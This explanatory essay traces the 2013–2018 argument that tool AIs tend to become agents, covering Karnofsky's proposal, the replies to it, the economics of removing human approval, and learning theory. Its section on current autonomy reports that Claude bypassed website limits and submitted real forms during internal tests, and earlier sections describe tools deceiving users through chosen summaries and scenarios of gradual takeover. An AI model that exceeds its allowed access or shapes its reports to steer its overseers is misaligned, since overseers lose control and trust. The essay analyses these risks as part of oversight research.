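# The argument that tool AIs tend to become agents, 2013 to 2018

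## What did "tool AI" mean, and what was in dispute by 2013?

Tool AI is a proposed form of advanced artificial intelligence that computes and displays information or plans and leaves every action to a person. An agent AI, by contrast, chooses actions toward an objective and carries them out without approval of each one. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew this distinction in 2012 and argued that tools would be far safer than agents and still extremely useful. Between 2013 and 2018, several writers argued that tool AI would give way to agent AI. Some argued that competition rewards whoever takes the human out of the process. Others argued that a system learns better if it can act, that a powerful enough tool may contain a planner of its own, or that people who repeatedly follow a tool's advice make it an agent in practice. These arguments have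 different premises, and one can accept any of them while rejecting the rest.

### Karnofsky's proposal

The proposal came from *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), which explained why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of future AI. As Karnofsky understood the Institute's position, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system far more intelligent than humans in every relevant way, would have a utility function, which is a rule for scoring possible outcomes, and would act to get the highest score it could. Whether the AGI was safe would depend on getting that rule right. Karnofsky thought people would almost certainly get it wrong, and put the chance of disaster above 90% even if a hundred experts had checked the design. He also thought the Institute had not addressed why an AGI should pursue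 anything in the world at all.

His example was Google Maps, which he described as considering several routes, scoring each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and showing the best one. The driver can follow that route, ignore it, or change the settings and ask again. Nothing in this process would cause the program to deceive the driver.

Karnofsky then generalised the example into two sets of instructions. Both begin with the same calculation, a search for the action $A$ that does most for some parameter $P$, given a data set $D$:

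$$A^* = \arg\max_A \; P(A \mid D)$$

After calculating the highest-scoring action, $A^*$, an agent executes it. A tool instead summarises the calculation for the user: what $A^*$ is, what it would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions scored well. Programmers can replace execution with display wherever the calculation can be separated from the step that follows, and Karnofsky believed that this was possible with nearly all existing software. IBM's Watson, which spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as easily list its candidate answers with their scores. He was less sure that AGI would allow the same separation. His tentative intuition was that intelligence itself consists of considering possible actions and scoring them before taking any.

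He also distinguished the tool from the oracle, a system whose only output is answers to questions. In the discussions he had read, an oracle was either a hostile agent locked in a box or an agent with a carefully built goal of answering helpfully. A tool would have no standing goal, not even the goal of answering helpfully.

Karnofsky answered some objections in advance. One was that a machine must act in order to gather data. He replied that a tool takes its data as fixed and can print a request for more, with its reasons. Another was that AGI will come from a program that rewrites itself. He replied that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and come out as a better tool. The objection that mattered most for the later debate was that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He did not deny this, but said that anyone reckless enough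 to do it would also ignore the Institute's safety theory, so the remedy was security measures against the launch of such agents. This is a reasonable answer to the question of whether to fund the Institute, but it leaves open whether agents would replace tools.

The idea and the best objection to its stability were both already a year old by then. In a published email exchange, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed a sketch of a "Google Maps AGI", a short loop of code that predicts and scores the outcome of each possible action, then reports the action with the highest score. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and supporter of the Institute, pointed out that somebody could add a trivial "master" program that keeps querying the predictor and carries out the actions it returns. For example, the master program could repeatedly query which packets to send to the internet to minimise the oxygen in the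 atmosphere. Karnofsky granted that such an extension was probably, though not definitely, easy. Tallinn also asked whether competing groups would feel pressure to cut the time their systems spend waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed but did not think this very relevant, because he expected that the first reckless owner of such a system would probably win with or without self-modification.

Separability also means that if a programmer can turn an agent into a tool by changing the last instruction, another programmer can turn the tool back into an agent the same way.

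### The replies of 2012

Both main replies criticised the display step. Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, pointed out that a real plan would consist of steps like funding one laboratory or emailing one politician, so people would have to judge it almost entirely by the machine's summary of where it leads, and a summary can omit what matters. If the machine favours summaries that people will later approve of, its top plan could be to kill everyone, described as "cure all humans". Armstrong rated the tool slightly safer than an agent, "but not by much". Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, writing for the Institute, argued that "just show the user a plan" is simple only in English. A programmer has to turn it into a formal criterion for preferring one explanation to another, and the obvious criteria can produce harmful results. If the criterion is a good outcome, the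 winning explanation may be a falsehood that leads the user to produce that outcome. If the criterion is an accurate forecast, the machine may give a forecast that comes true because the user believed it. Yudkowsky borrowed a reader's example of a patient who asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, reads that death is certain, and commits suicide. Asking for reasons does not help much either, since a chess computer's reason for a move is a tree of billions of positions.

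One commenter under Armstrong's post complained that Armstrong had assumed an opaque machine, while Karnofsky seemed to have in mind something more transparent and much less powerful. That reading seems to fit Karnofsky's examples, but it fits his conclusion less well, because the conclusion was about AGI.

### Bostrom's four types and Grace's two axes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom added to the debate's vocabulary in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which sorts advanced AI into oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools. Grace (2014) summarised these categories in *Superintelligence 15*, a guide for an online reading group on the book. Of the examples below, the calculator is Bostrom's, and the robot and the trading system come from a member of the group.

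| Type | What it does | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions and does nothing else | Pocket calculator |
| Genie | Carries out a high-level command, then waits for another | Industrial robot |
| Sovereign | Acts on its own in pursuit of objectives that may be long-range | Automated trading system |
| Tool | Does a job without pursuing a goal | Route planner, as Karnofsky described it |

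The types overlap. An oracle can be a tool in Bostrom's sense, or it can be a goal-driven agent whose builders let it act only by answering questions. Genies and sovereigns differ only slightly, and either could describe what it is about to do before doing it. The reading-group member who supplied the examples classed GPS driving assistants as genies, although Karnofsky's model of a tool was a route planner. Bostrom held that each type could more or less emulate the others, so they differ as approaches to keeping control rather than in what they can ultimately achieve. This led Grace to ask how likely each type is to turn into another.

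Grace also proposed two axes underlying the types. Goal-directedness is the extent to which a system acts on a set of preferences, as opposed to reacting to stimuli or following rules regardless of the consequences. Oversight is the degree to which humans have a continuing say in what the system does. A sovereign is high on goal-directedness and low on oversight, a genie is high on both, and a tool in the usual sense is low on goal-directedness and high on oversight. Systems low on both are what Grace called "autonomous tools", such as a program that reads scientific papers all day and produces readable science books, without trying to get better at it or to bring anything about. She thought such systems plausible only for a limited range of tasks, because a machine that directs itself less generally needs more direction from a person.

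The axes are more useful than the types for following the later arguments, because a tool can become more like an agent along either axis alone. An owner can stop overseeing a system that has no real goals, and a system can come to pursue a goal while a person still approves every step. Arguments from competition are about the loss of oversight, while arguments about hidden planners are about systems developing goals.

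### Three senses of "agent"

Writers on both sides used "agent" for at least three properties. One is acting without approval, meaning that the system's output changes something before a person has agreed to it. Another is predicting how each possible output would affect the world and choosing among them on that basis. The last is starting work unprompted. Three ordinary devices differ in which of these properties they have.

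| Device | Acts without approval | Chooses outputs for their effects | Starts unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | No: the driver decides | No: it scores routes, not the driver's response to the display | No: it waits for a query |
| Thermostat | Yes: it switches the heating itself | No: it follows a fixed rule about temperature | Yes, once someone has set it |
| Trading program | Yes: it places the orders | Only if it forecasts what each order will bring about and picks the best | Yes, whenever the market meets its conditions |

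Acting without approval and starting unprompted occur together in these three cases, but a system can do one without the other. A navigation app can warn of a traffic jam unprompted while leaving the driver to steer. An industrial robot starts only on command, then moves without further approval.

Karnofsky's two instruction sets differ only in whether a human approves the plan. His main safety claim, that a tool has no reason to deceive, does not follow from human approval. It depends on whether the system scores plans or messages. If it scores each plan by what would happen if somebody carried it out, a monstrous plan that would work appears openly at the top of the list, and the user rejects it. If it instead scores each message by what will happen once the user has read it, a soothing description beats an honest one whenever it does more for $P$, and the calculation includes how to steer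 the human who approves plans. The worst cases in Armstrong and Yudkowsky mostly come from scoring messages. Karnofsky meant a system that scores plans, so objections based on scoring messages do not apply to his proposal. But his display step still needs some standard for a good summary, and he did not supply one.

The same distinction helps clarify the dispute over what software normally does. Karnofsky held that practically all software can run as a tool and usually does. Yudkowsky answered with examples of programs that act without human approval: a computer reallocates its memory, a car applies stability control, and a high-frequency trading program places orders within microseconds. He argued that people overlook these because they notice only the small part of software they interact with, and that programmers leave the human out wherever the drawbacks of human advice outweigh its benefits.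 The examples seriously weaken Karnofsky's claim about the default, but they show only that acting without approval is common. Programs such as memory allocators do not evaluate possible futures of the world, and nobody in 2012 feared them.

### Supervised and reinforcement learning

Karnofsky's definition covers what happens to a system's output but not how the system learned to produce it. Later writers cared a good deal about how systems learn, so two terms need explaining.

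In supervised learning, a system trains on a fixed set of examples with known correct outputs. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), an essay by the pseudonymous independent writer Gwern, uses the example of chemical structures labeled by whether each turned out to be a useful drug. The program guesses a label, and the training procedure measures the error and adjusts the program's internal numbers to reduce it next time. After many rounds, the program can label new structures, and doctors decide which of them to test on patients.

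In reinforcement learning, the system tries an action, receives a reward, possibly much later, and adjusts toward the actions that bring more reward. Nobody gives it the correct output. A game-playing program can learn this way from wins and losses alone. It has to try moves whose value it does not yet know, and its choices determine what data it learns from. Active learning falls between supervised and reinforcement learning because the system learns from correct answers but chooses which data to ask for next.

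Gwern treats tools as the products of supervised learning (or of unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without labels) and agents as the products of reinforcement learning. This match is convenient but loose, because a program that learned chess by reinforcement can recommend a move without playing it, and a spam filter that learned from labelled emails can delete messages without asking anyone. Evidence that reinforcement learning yields more capable systems therefore does not by itself show that people must let those systems act.

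### The main texts, 2013 to 2018

The first exchanges, mainly about whether anyone could build a safe tool, ended without agreement. Karnofsky, who changed his view in 2016, attributed his disagreement with Yudkowsky to intuitions about a technology whose details nobody knew, and saw no clear way to resolve it. The texts that followed these exchanges focused more on whether a tool would remain a tool. The dates of the forum posts below come from LessWrong's *Tool AI* page, which also dates Karnofsky's essay to 11 May 2012; Gwern misdates it to May 2013.

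- **2014:** Bostrom, *Superintelligence*, chapter 10. A powerful tool would be a search process, a procedure that examines many candidate solutions and keeps the best, and the search may turn up dangerous plans or planners. Conclusion: tools can hide agents.
- **4 July 2014:** Armstrong, *Tools want to become agents*. A planning tool may find that the best plan is to turn the tool itself into an agent. Conclusion: tools can hide agents, here inside a recommendation.
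- **23 and 30 December 2014:** Grace's two reading-group guides to Bostrom's chapter. Human oversight may be too slow and costly for overseen systems to compete. Conclusion: people will build agents.
- **2016, with later additions:** Gwern, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Agents are worth more to their owners, and they also learn better. Conclusions: people will build agents, and tools will be weaker. A passage on drivers who follow route planners supports a further conclusion, that tools in use behave like agents.

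## Would people give AI systems the power to act because it pays?

The economic argument for agents has four steps.

1. People want outcomes, and they value advice only as a way of getting them.
2. Human approval of each action takes time and money.
3. An owner who drops the approval step gains on rivals who keep it.
4. The rivals therefore drop it too, and autonomy spreads.

The cost of approving an AI system's actions is enough to tempt even an owner with no rivals to drop the approval step. Competition adds pressure, because an owner who keeps the step may lose business to one who doesn't. A law that binds every competitor can remove that pressure, but approval remains as slow and costly as before.

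Gwern argued that people want outcomes rather than advice. Drivers want to reach their destination, and traders want to profit from a stock they will hold for microseconds. This is right when people know what outcome they want and can say so. It is less convincing for a patient choosing between treatments or a minister weighing a policy, who may want advice because they have not yet settled on an outcome.

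### From automation to release

In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), a survey whose first version dates from 2013, Kaj Sotala of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, observed that firms automate labour to reduce costs and improve efficiency and quality. A machine may be cheaper even when it does a job only almost as well as a person. Existing AI often needed major changes for each new task, so they argued that an AGI that could learn new tasks without re-engineering would make replacing people much cheaper. Partial automation adds to the incentive, because the remaining work requires flexibility and makes up a growing share of the economy.

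The survey then applied this reasoning to oracles, arguing that any restriction on what a system may do makes it less useful to its owner, so some owners will lift it. Sotala and Yampolskiy expected autonomous systems to dominate any broad field with high stakes, opponents and a need to act fast. Once one side in such a field hands over control, the other has little choice but to do the same. They still thought oracles were safer than freely acting AGIs and a useful step toward safe ones. But they did not consider an oracle a solution by itself, because its owner could turn it into an agent fairly easily and many owners would have a reason to.

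Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, described the long-run version, in which simple systems gain responsibilities through successive upgrades until they control large parts of society. In a companion post, Sotala asked why anyone would deliberately release an AI that they had managed to contain, and listed economic benefit and competitive pressure first. An owner might also think confinement unethical, or come to see the system as something like a child that deserves its freedom. Researchers might release it because they believed it was too weak to do harm or that they had given it human values. Sotala also took from the economist James Miller the point that a person who was dying or losing a war might rationally prefer a small chance of rescue by a dangerous AI to near-certain death. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic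 AI Risk”*, a summary of a forthcoming book chapter, added criminal and terrorist purposes.

"Disjunctive" here means that any one of these routes is enough. The list is a good argument that universal restraint would be hard to secure, since a single desperate or overconfident owner could break it. It is a much weaker argument that agents will become the normal product. That claim depends almost entirely on the economic motive, which applies to every firm because all firms have costs, and not only to the few owners who are desperate.

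### The arithmetic of approval

Gwern's argument about speed rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a whole process gains when one part of it gets faster. Suppose human approval takes a fraction $h$ of the time for each decision, and the machine's part of the work becomes $s$ times faster. Then the whole process speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

This factor stays below $1/h$ however large $s$ becomes. If approval takes half the time, improving the machine cannot more than double the number of decisions per hour. The law also limits what an owner gains by removing a minor step. Gwern says that eliminating a step that takes 10% of the time raises output by at most 10%, but the exact gain is about 11%, because output is multiplied by $1/0.9$.

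In the following illustration, the machine and the reviewer each start out needing five seconds per decision.

| Machine speed | Time per decision, with approval | Output compared with the start | Reviewer's share of the time | Gain from now removing the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 s | 1× | 50% | 2× |
| 2× faster | 7.5 s | 1.33× | 67% | 3× |
| 10× faster | 5.5 s | 1.82× | 91% | 11× |
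| 100× faster | 5.05 s | 1.98× | 99% | 101× |

The last column shows that each improvement to the machine increases the reward for removing the reviewer, even though the reviewer always takes five seconds. An owner who accepts human review today may therefore want to remove it after an upgrade.

The calculation assumes one reviewer who handles decisions one at a time. An owner who hires ten reviewers to work in parallel can get ten times the output for ten times the wages, but each decision still waits five seconds for approval. The cap therefore matters most where delay itself does harm, as in trading or missile defence. If a task takes a year, even a day spent on approval hardly matters. Where delay does little harm, the main cost of approval is wages, which the owner can cut by having people check only a sample of decisions or only the largest ones.

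Speed also has to pay for any extra errors. Take the original machine, which makes 360 decisions an hour with a reviewer and 720 without. Suppose that each decision earns $1, and that errors occur in one decision in 1,000 with the reviewer and one in 100 without. (These are invented figures, and they leave out the reviewer's wage, which would tilt the result somewhat toward autonomy.) If an error costs $L$ dollars, the two arrangements earn the same when

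$$360\,(1 - 0.001L) = 720\,(1 - 0.01L)$$

which gives $L \approx 53$. Removing the reviewer pays if an error costs less than about $53. More generally, if each decision earns $v$, the error rates are $e_h$ with the human and $e_a$ without, and removing the human multiplies output by $k$, the break-even cost is

$$L^* = \frac{v\,(k-1)}{k\,e_a - e_h}$$

For the machine that is ten times faster, $k$ is 11 and the break-even cost rises to about $92, but no increase in speed can raise it above $100. At $100, losses from errors cancel out the average earnings, and above that, a faster machine only loses money faster. Gwern argued that an AI could be worth using in place of a person even if it were worse in many respects, as long as it was better on something like cost or speed. That holds only while the average unapproved decision still makes money, and beyond that point the owner needs a more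 reliable machine.

### Trading and the Knight Capital loss

High-frequency trading fits this arithmetic well because a delay can make a trade worthless. Sotala and Yampolskiy used it as their leading example of work too fast for a human in the loop. They added that longer-term investors also benefit from acting faster than their competitors.

The period's best-known failure happened at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the servers of its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to market. A technician missed one of the eight servers, which still held a function that had been out of use since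 2003. Because of a change made in 2005, the function no longer registered when it had filled an order. On 1 August, incoming orders triggered it. In about 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

Human monitoring did little to help. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The firm's main risk monitor relied entirely on people watching it, but did not show them the limits they were supposed to enforce. Senior staff saw the positions growing. In one attempted fix, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which triggered the old function there too.

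Gwern found the episode unsurprising, since no profitable firm in this business could keep many humans in the loop. Sotala took it as evidence that some companies will risk enormous losses if the potential profit is large enough. Both readings are reasonable, but the SEC mostly criticized Knight for lacking automatic controls. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it, and none that stopped trading when the whole firm passed a preset limit. A system can be too fast for human approval and still have limits that people set in advance. The router was an agent only in the sense that it acted without approval. It followed fixed rules and did not predict how its orders would affect the market or Knight.

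### From "in the loop" to "on the loop"

Military writers distinguish a human in the loop, who must approve each action, from a human on the loop, who watches and may intervene. Sotala and Yampolskiy, citing the machine-ethics writers Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, reported that the US military eventually wanted to move the operators of armed robots from in the loop to on the loop. They also cited a Human Rights Watch report on missile-defense systems, whose operators had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. Sotala added in a companion post that this may be too little time for a meaningful decision.

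Staffing also created pressure for autonomy. In 2000 Congress told the armed forces to make a third of their deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010, and a third of their ground combat vehicles by 2015. Unmanned drones still needed remote pilots, along with communications links that an enemy could jam. According to Gwern, the Air Force found it extremely difficult to hire and keep enough drone pilots, and there were signs that operational pressure was leading them to approve actions without real scrutiny. Removing crews from vehicles therefore gave the military a new reason to replace the remote pilots too. Gwern later added to the essay that by 2019 Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons whose actions people could only audit afterwards.

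This is decent evidence about incentives and intentions, but not much evidence of how many weapons fired without approval. The missile defences are the closest examples, but the survey classifies them as automatic rather than autonomous because they run pre-programmed sequences in a structured setting.

### When the human makes the result worse

Gwern also argued that a human can go from being slow but useful to causing more errors than they prevent, and gave the example of "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. In Gwern's account, grandmasters in the late 1990s chose most of the moves themselves and used the computer to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players no longer had to be grandmasters. They let their programs do most of the playing and chose among the moves that several programs suggested. From around 2007, more and more wins came from human mistakes that the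 opposing program could exploit, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. The human's remaining job was largely to prepare openings before the game.

If this history is right, a valuable reviewer can become harmful simply because the machine improves. In the break-even formula, $e_h$ then exceeds $e_a$, so an owner would drop the reviewer even if approval took no time. But chess is unusually favourable to this outcome because it has fixed rules and a clear result, and a lost game harms nobody outside it.

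Gwern's other example was aviation. Human error causes the overwhelming majority of accidents, and Gwern wrote that it was unclear whether a human pilot makes a flight safer overall. The accident figures can't settle this, because they leave out the accidents that pilots prevented. Airlines still put pilots in the cockpit, so doubts about the value of human oversight have not been enough to end it.

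### Google's data-centre cooling

The clearest case of a tool becoming an agent in this period came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and involved no race with a rival. In 2016 DeepMind reported on a system that recommended settings for the pumps, chillers and other cooling equipment in Google's data centres. The team had trained neural networks on past sensor readings to predict a building's energy efficiency. Further networks predicted its temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would stay within operating limits. In a test at a live data centre, the system cut the energy used for cooling by 40% and the site's overhead, meaning energy that does not go to the computers, by 15%.

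Two years later, Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, announced that the AI now operated the cooling directly. They said this was because data-centre operators had found that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Every five minutes, the new system predicted the effects of possible actions, discarded those it had low confidence in, and sent the best of the rest to the data centre, where local software checked them against its own safety limits before carrying them out. The savings rose from 12% at launch to around 30% after nine months.

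The move from advice to direct control supports the claim that approval is costly, since the owner mainly saved labour. It does not show that direct control saved more energy. The 40% saving from advice came from a test at one data centre, while the 30% saving from direct control was an average measured against past performance, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Gamble and Gao also said that they had deliberately kept the direct-control system within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety.

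The operators also set the system's limits and could take over at any time, leaving ordinary rules to run the cooling. The system had become an agent in two senses, because it acted without approval and chose actions for their predicted effects, but only within a single task whose limits people had set in advance.

### Rare disasters, liability and regulation

Gwern conceded that regulation, fear of very bad outcomes and worries about correlated failures (such as someone hacking a whole fleet of drones) could slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". How much this concession weakens the argument depends on whether owners notice and pay for the harm their systems might do.

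Owners may not notice in time that removing a reviewer was a mistake. Suppose that the machine that makes 720 unapproved decisions an hour at $1 each also makes an error once in a million decisions, which costs $2 million and which a reviewer would have caught. This lowers the expected value of each decision by $2, so removing the reviewer is a bad bargain. Yet on average the machine would run day and night for 58 days before the error occurred, and until then removing the reviewer would look like a success in the accounts. Smaller accidents can serve as warnings, but only if owners draw general lessons from them. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks mistakenly generated live quotes from test data. The SEC found that the firm dealt with that specific fault but did not ask whether its other systems needed better controls.

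Liability helps only up to the amount a company can pay, because the company has little financial reason to care about damage beyond that. Sotala made the related point that established companies may hold back because they have a lot to lose from a malfunction, which gives startups a reason to try to beat them with autonomous AI. If that is right, caution among large firms could slow the spread of autonomous AI without stopping it.

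Regulation had a mixed record at Knight. A 2010 SEC rule required brokers to control the risks of automated access to markets, and most of it had been in force for a year when the router failed. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the rule. The fine was under 3% of what Knight had lost, so it can't have added much to the deterrent. The rule allowed automatic trading within limits and did not require a human to approve trades.

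Rules that require human involvement can last a long time if regulators can inspect everyone who might break them, which is easier with airlines than with rival armies. So Gwern is right that the pressure to give AI systems the power to act persists, but it does not produce agents if a law holds indefinitely.

### From tasks to open-ended goals

Trading, missile defence, chess and cooling are all bounded tasks. In none of these cases did an owner give a machine an open-ended objective, such as increasing a company's value by whatever means it could find. The economic case for removing human approval is also stronger for bounded tasks. When decisions are frequent and similar, approving each one takes a lot of time, and the owner can measure the system's error rate. Major strategic decisions are rare and unlike one another, a board can spend a week on each with relatively little loss, and one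 mistake may be ruinous. For these decisions, it usually makes more economic sense to keep the human.

Sotala would reply that the boundary moves. The survey listed corporate management among the fields that could use all the intelligence they could get. The 2016 companion post argued that a business might run better with an AI in charge, because the AI could handle more information and would be free of office politics, and that competitors would then have to do the same. The 2018 summary describes a "gradual takeover" scenario in which companies, governments and individuals hand over one function after another to narrow systems. Upgrades make some of these systems general, and by the time people see the risk, too much depends on the systems.

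The step from running a task to running a firm is an extrapolation that no case from the period tests. But in the gradual version of the argument, no one has to decide to give an AI system an open-ended goal. If each owner keeps delegating a little more because it is profitable, the result could be a company or an economy in which people oversee very little.

### How much autonomy users grant now

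Evidence from 2026 is more relevant to this question, because coding agents get a goal and choose their own steps. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic examined its own agent, Claude Code, which writes and runs software. By default, the user must approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users. Many users therefore seem to move from in the loop to on the loop, as the military planned to, and for a similar reason, since approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply.

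Some of the increase may come from selection, since people who distrust the product are less likely to use it 750 times. But other figures show a similar trend. From August to December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, though it then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that growing trust or more ambitious use accounted for part of it. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, so long unsupervised runs were still rare.

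Anthropic also looked at nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, which Anthropic treats as an upper bound because its classifier tended to overcount human involvement. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions, and software is easier to test and undo than most work, so trust may grow more slowly in medicine or law. These figures stop in early 2026, and use has grown since. A later Anthropic study, with data up to April 2026, reported that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

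On the whole, this is good evidence that users give up step-by-step approval when it gets in their way. It is weaker evidence about competition, because Anthropic did not measure whether users who gave up approval outperformed those who kept it. Anthropic also believes that its models could handle more autonomy than users allow them, so adoption was lagging behind capability. It recommends against laws that require a person to approve every action, because it thinks they would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It prefers that people be able to monitor and intervene. Anthropic sells these agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The recommendation is plausible for code that a user can test and restore, but monitoring and intervening did not help Knight's staff at 1,500 trades a second.

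Owners do sometimes take autonomy back from AI systems. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported in October that Anthropic had cut off live web access in its internal evaluations. Claude had submitted real forms on websites and worked around sites' restrictions, both in tests and in internal use. So a company with strong commercial reasons to favour agents decided that some of their freedom was not worth the risk. Anthropic probably gave up fairly little, since testers can often use simulated websites and companies don't lose customers to rivals for running internal tests off the live web. A business that earns its money from agents working on real websites would lose much more by cutting off their access.

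## Does the ability to act make a system better at learning?

The pressure to remove human approval would exist even if tools and agents were equally intelligent, but Gwern argued that agents would be more intelligent. He expected them to be better than tools at prediction and inference as well as at action, because a method that learns which actions succeed can also learn which data to study, how long to compute, and how to design the next network. If so, an owner who insists on a tool would get a system that is less intelligent as well as slower.

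### The superset argument

Gwern supports the claim with what the essay calls a "trivial proof". Its steps are as follows.

1. An agent can do everything a tool can do, namely communicate its conclusions, and can take other actions as well.
2. An agent can decline to take those other actions, which reduces it to a tool.
3. Where other actions do not help, the agent will decline them and do as well as the tool.
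4. Where they do help, the agent can take them and do better.
5. So an agent always matches or exceeds a tool.

Gwern made this conditional on the agent having enough data to learn when to stop acting and a long enough horizon for the gains from exploration to outweigh the losses. Gwern also acknowledged that someone could accept the proof and still think agents and tools are equally intelligent, since "matches or exceeds" includes the case where they are equal.

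The claims about what an agent *can* do are hard to dispute. If $\Pi_{\text{tool}}$ is the set of policies (rules for choosing what to do) open to a tool, $\Pi_{\text{agent}}$ is the larger set open to an agent, and $V$ measures performance, then

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{agent}}} V(\pi) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{tool}}} V(\pi)$$

The best policy in a set is always at least as good as the best policy in any subset of it. But training on a finite amount of data usually finds a policy worse than the best, and a larger set of options can make the result worse. Whether an agent will decline unhelpful actions depends on the policy that training finds, so comparing the best policies doesn't show that it will.

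Bandit problems make the handicap measurable. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown average payoffs, and its regret is the amount it loses compared with always picking the best one. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space* (2025) uses a standard upper bound on regret over $N$ rounds, which grows with the square root of the number of options. If a learner is restricted to a subset $\mathcal{A}$ of the options, whose best member falls short of the overall best by $g$ per round on average, the bound becomes

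$$C\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|\, N \log N} \;+\; N g$$

where $C$ is a constant. Going from 4 options to 400 multiplies the square-root term by ten, so a well-chosen subset can do better than the full set that contains it. The restriction also has a price, $Ng$, which grows faster than the square-root term and eventually outweighs it. If $C$ is 1 and the subset's best option falls short by 0.1 per round, the bound for 4 options stays below the bound for 400 until about round 420,000. (These are upper bounds, so real learners could cross over much earlier or later.) So Gwern's condition about sufficient data matters a lot. The superset argument is about the long run, and the long run can be very long.

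A system with good records of past behaviour may also gain nothing from being free to explore. *Policy Finetuning* (2021) considers a reinforcement learner that has access to an existing policy. The learner can use only data that the policy generates, ignore the policy and explore from scratch, or combine the two approaches. The paper proves that in the worst case no combination beats the better of the first two options.

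The condition about a distant enough horizon assumes that the agent can recover what it loses by exploring, which is false if a mistake is irreversible. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that are guaranteed to approach optimal performance in any computable environment. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, since it can never rule out that some rare option matters. They proved that, if the environment never offers near-maximal reward forever, the agent will with probability 1 either be destroyed or lose all access to situations in which it could be destroyed. For an advanced agent in the real world, losing that access would mean a huge loss of ability. An agent in a trap still counts as optimal under their definition, because no policy could do better from there.

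Practical agents do not explore this thoroughly, so the theorem does not imply that they will destroy themselves. But it does mean that "always matches or exceeds" is not guaranteed for an agent that learns by trial and error in a dangerous place. Cohen and colleagues proposed an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor and defers to them less and less often. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor.

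The proof also compares one machine with another, whereas a tool always has a user. Karnofsky's tool could print a request for more data, and the user could run an experiment to get it. Together, the tool and its user can therefore take many of the actions that the tool alone cannot.

### Choosing which question to ask

Gwern's clearest example of how choice can improve learning is active learning, in which the system chooses which data to ask for next. Dasgupta explains the standard case, finding a threshold on a line, in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*. Suppose a material fails above some unknown temperature, on a scale from 0 to 1, and an engineer wants to locate that threshold to within 0.01. Each test at a chosen temperature shows only whether the material fails.

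If the engineer tests temperatures at random and takes the lowest failure as the estimate, the estimate is off by more than 0.01 only when no test landed in the 0.01 just above the threshold. The chance of that is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, after 100 random tests, and it falls to 5% after about 300. Binary search needs far fewer tests. The engineer tests 0.5, then the middle of whichever half must contain the threshold, and so on. Each test halves the range, so after seven tests the range is 1/128 wide, or about 0.008.

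To learn a threshold to within an error of $\varepsilon$, a system needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ labels if the examples are chosen at random, but only on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ if it chooses them by binary search. According to *Activized Learning* (2011), $\log_2(m) + 1$ requested labels can replace $m$ random ones for this task.

| Error wanted | Random labels, order of | Binary-search labels |
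|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 7 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 20 |

Gwern quotes these rates and acknowledges that they come from a toy problem. They are still the standard example, used for instance in *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025). But binary search works so well because each answer rules out half of the remaining possibilities, and many problems do not allow questions like that.

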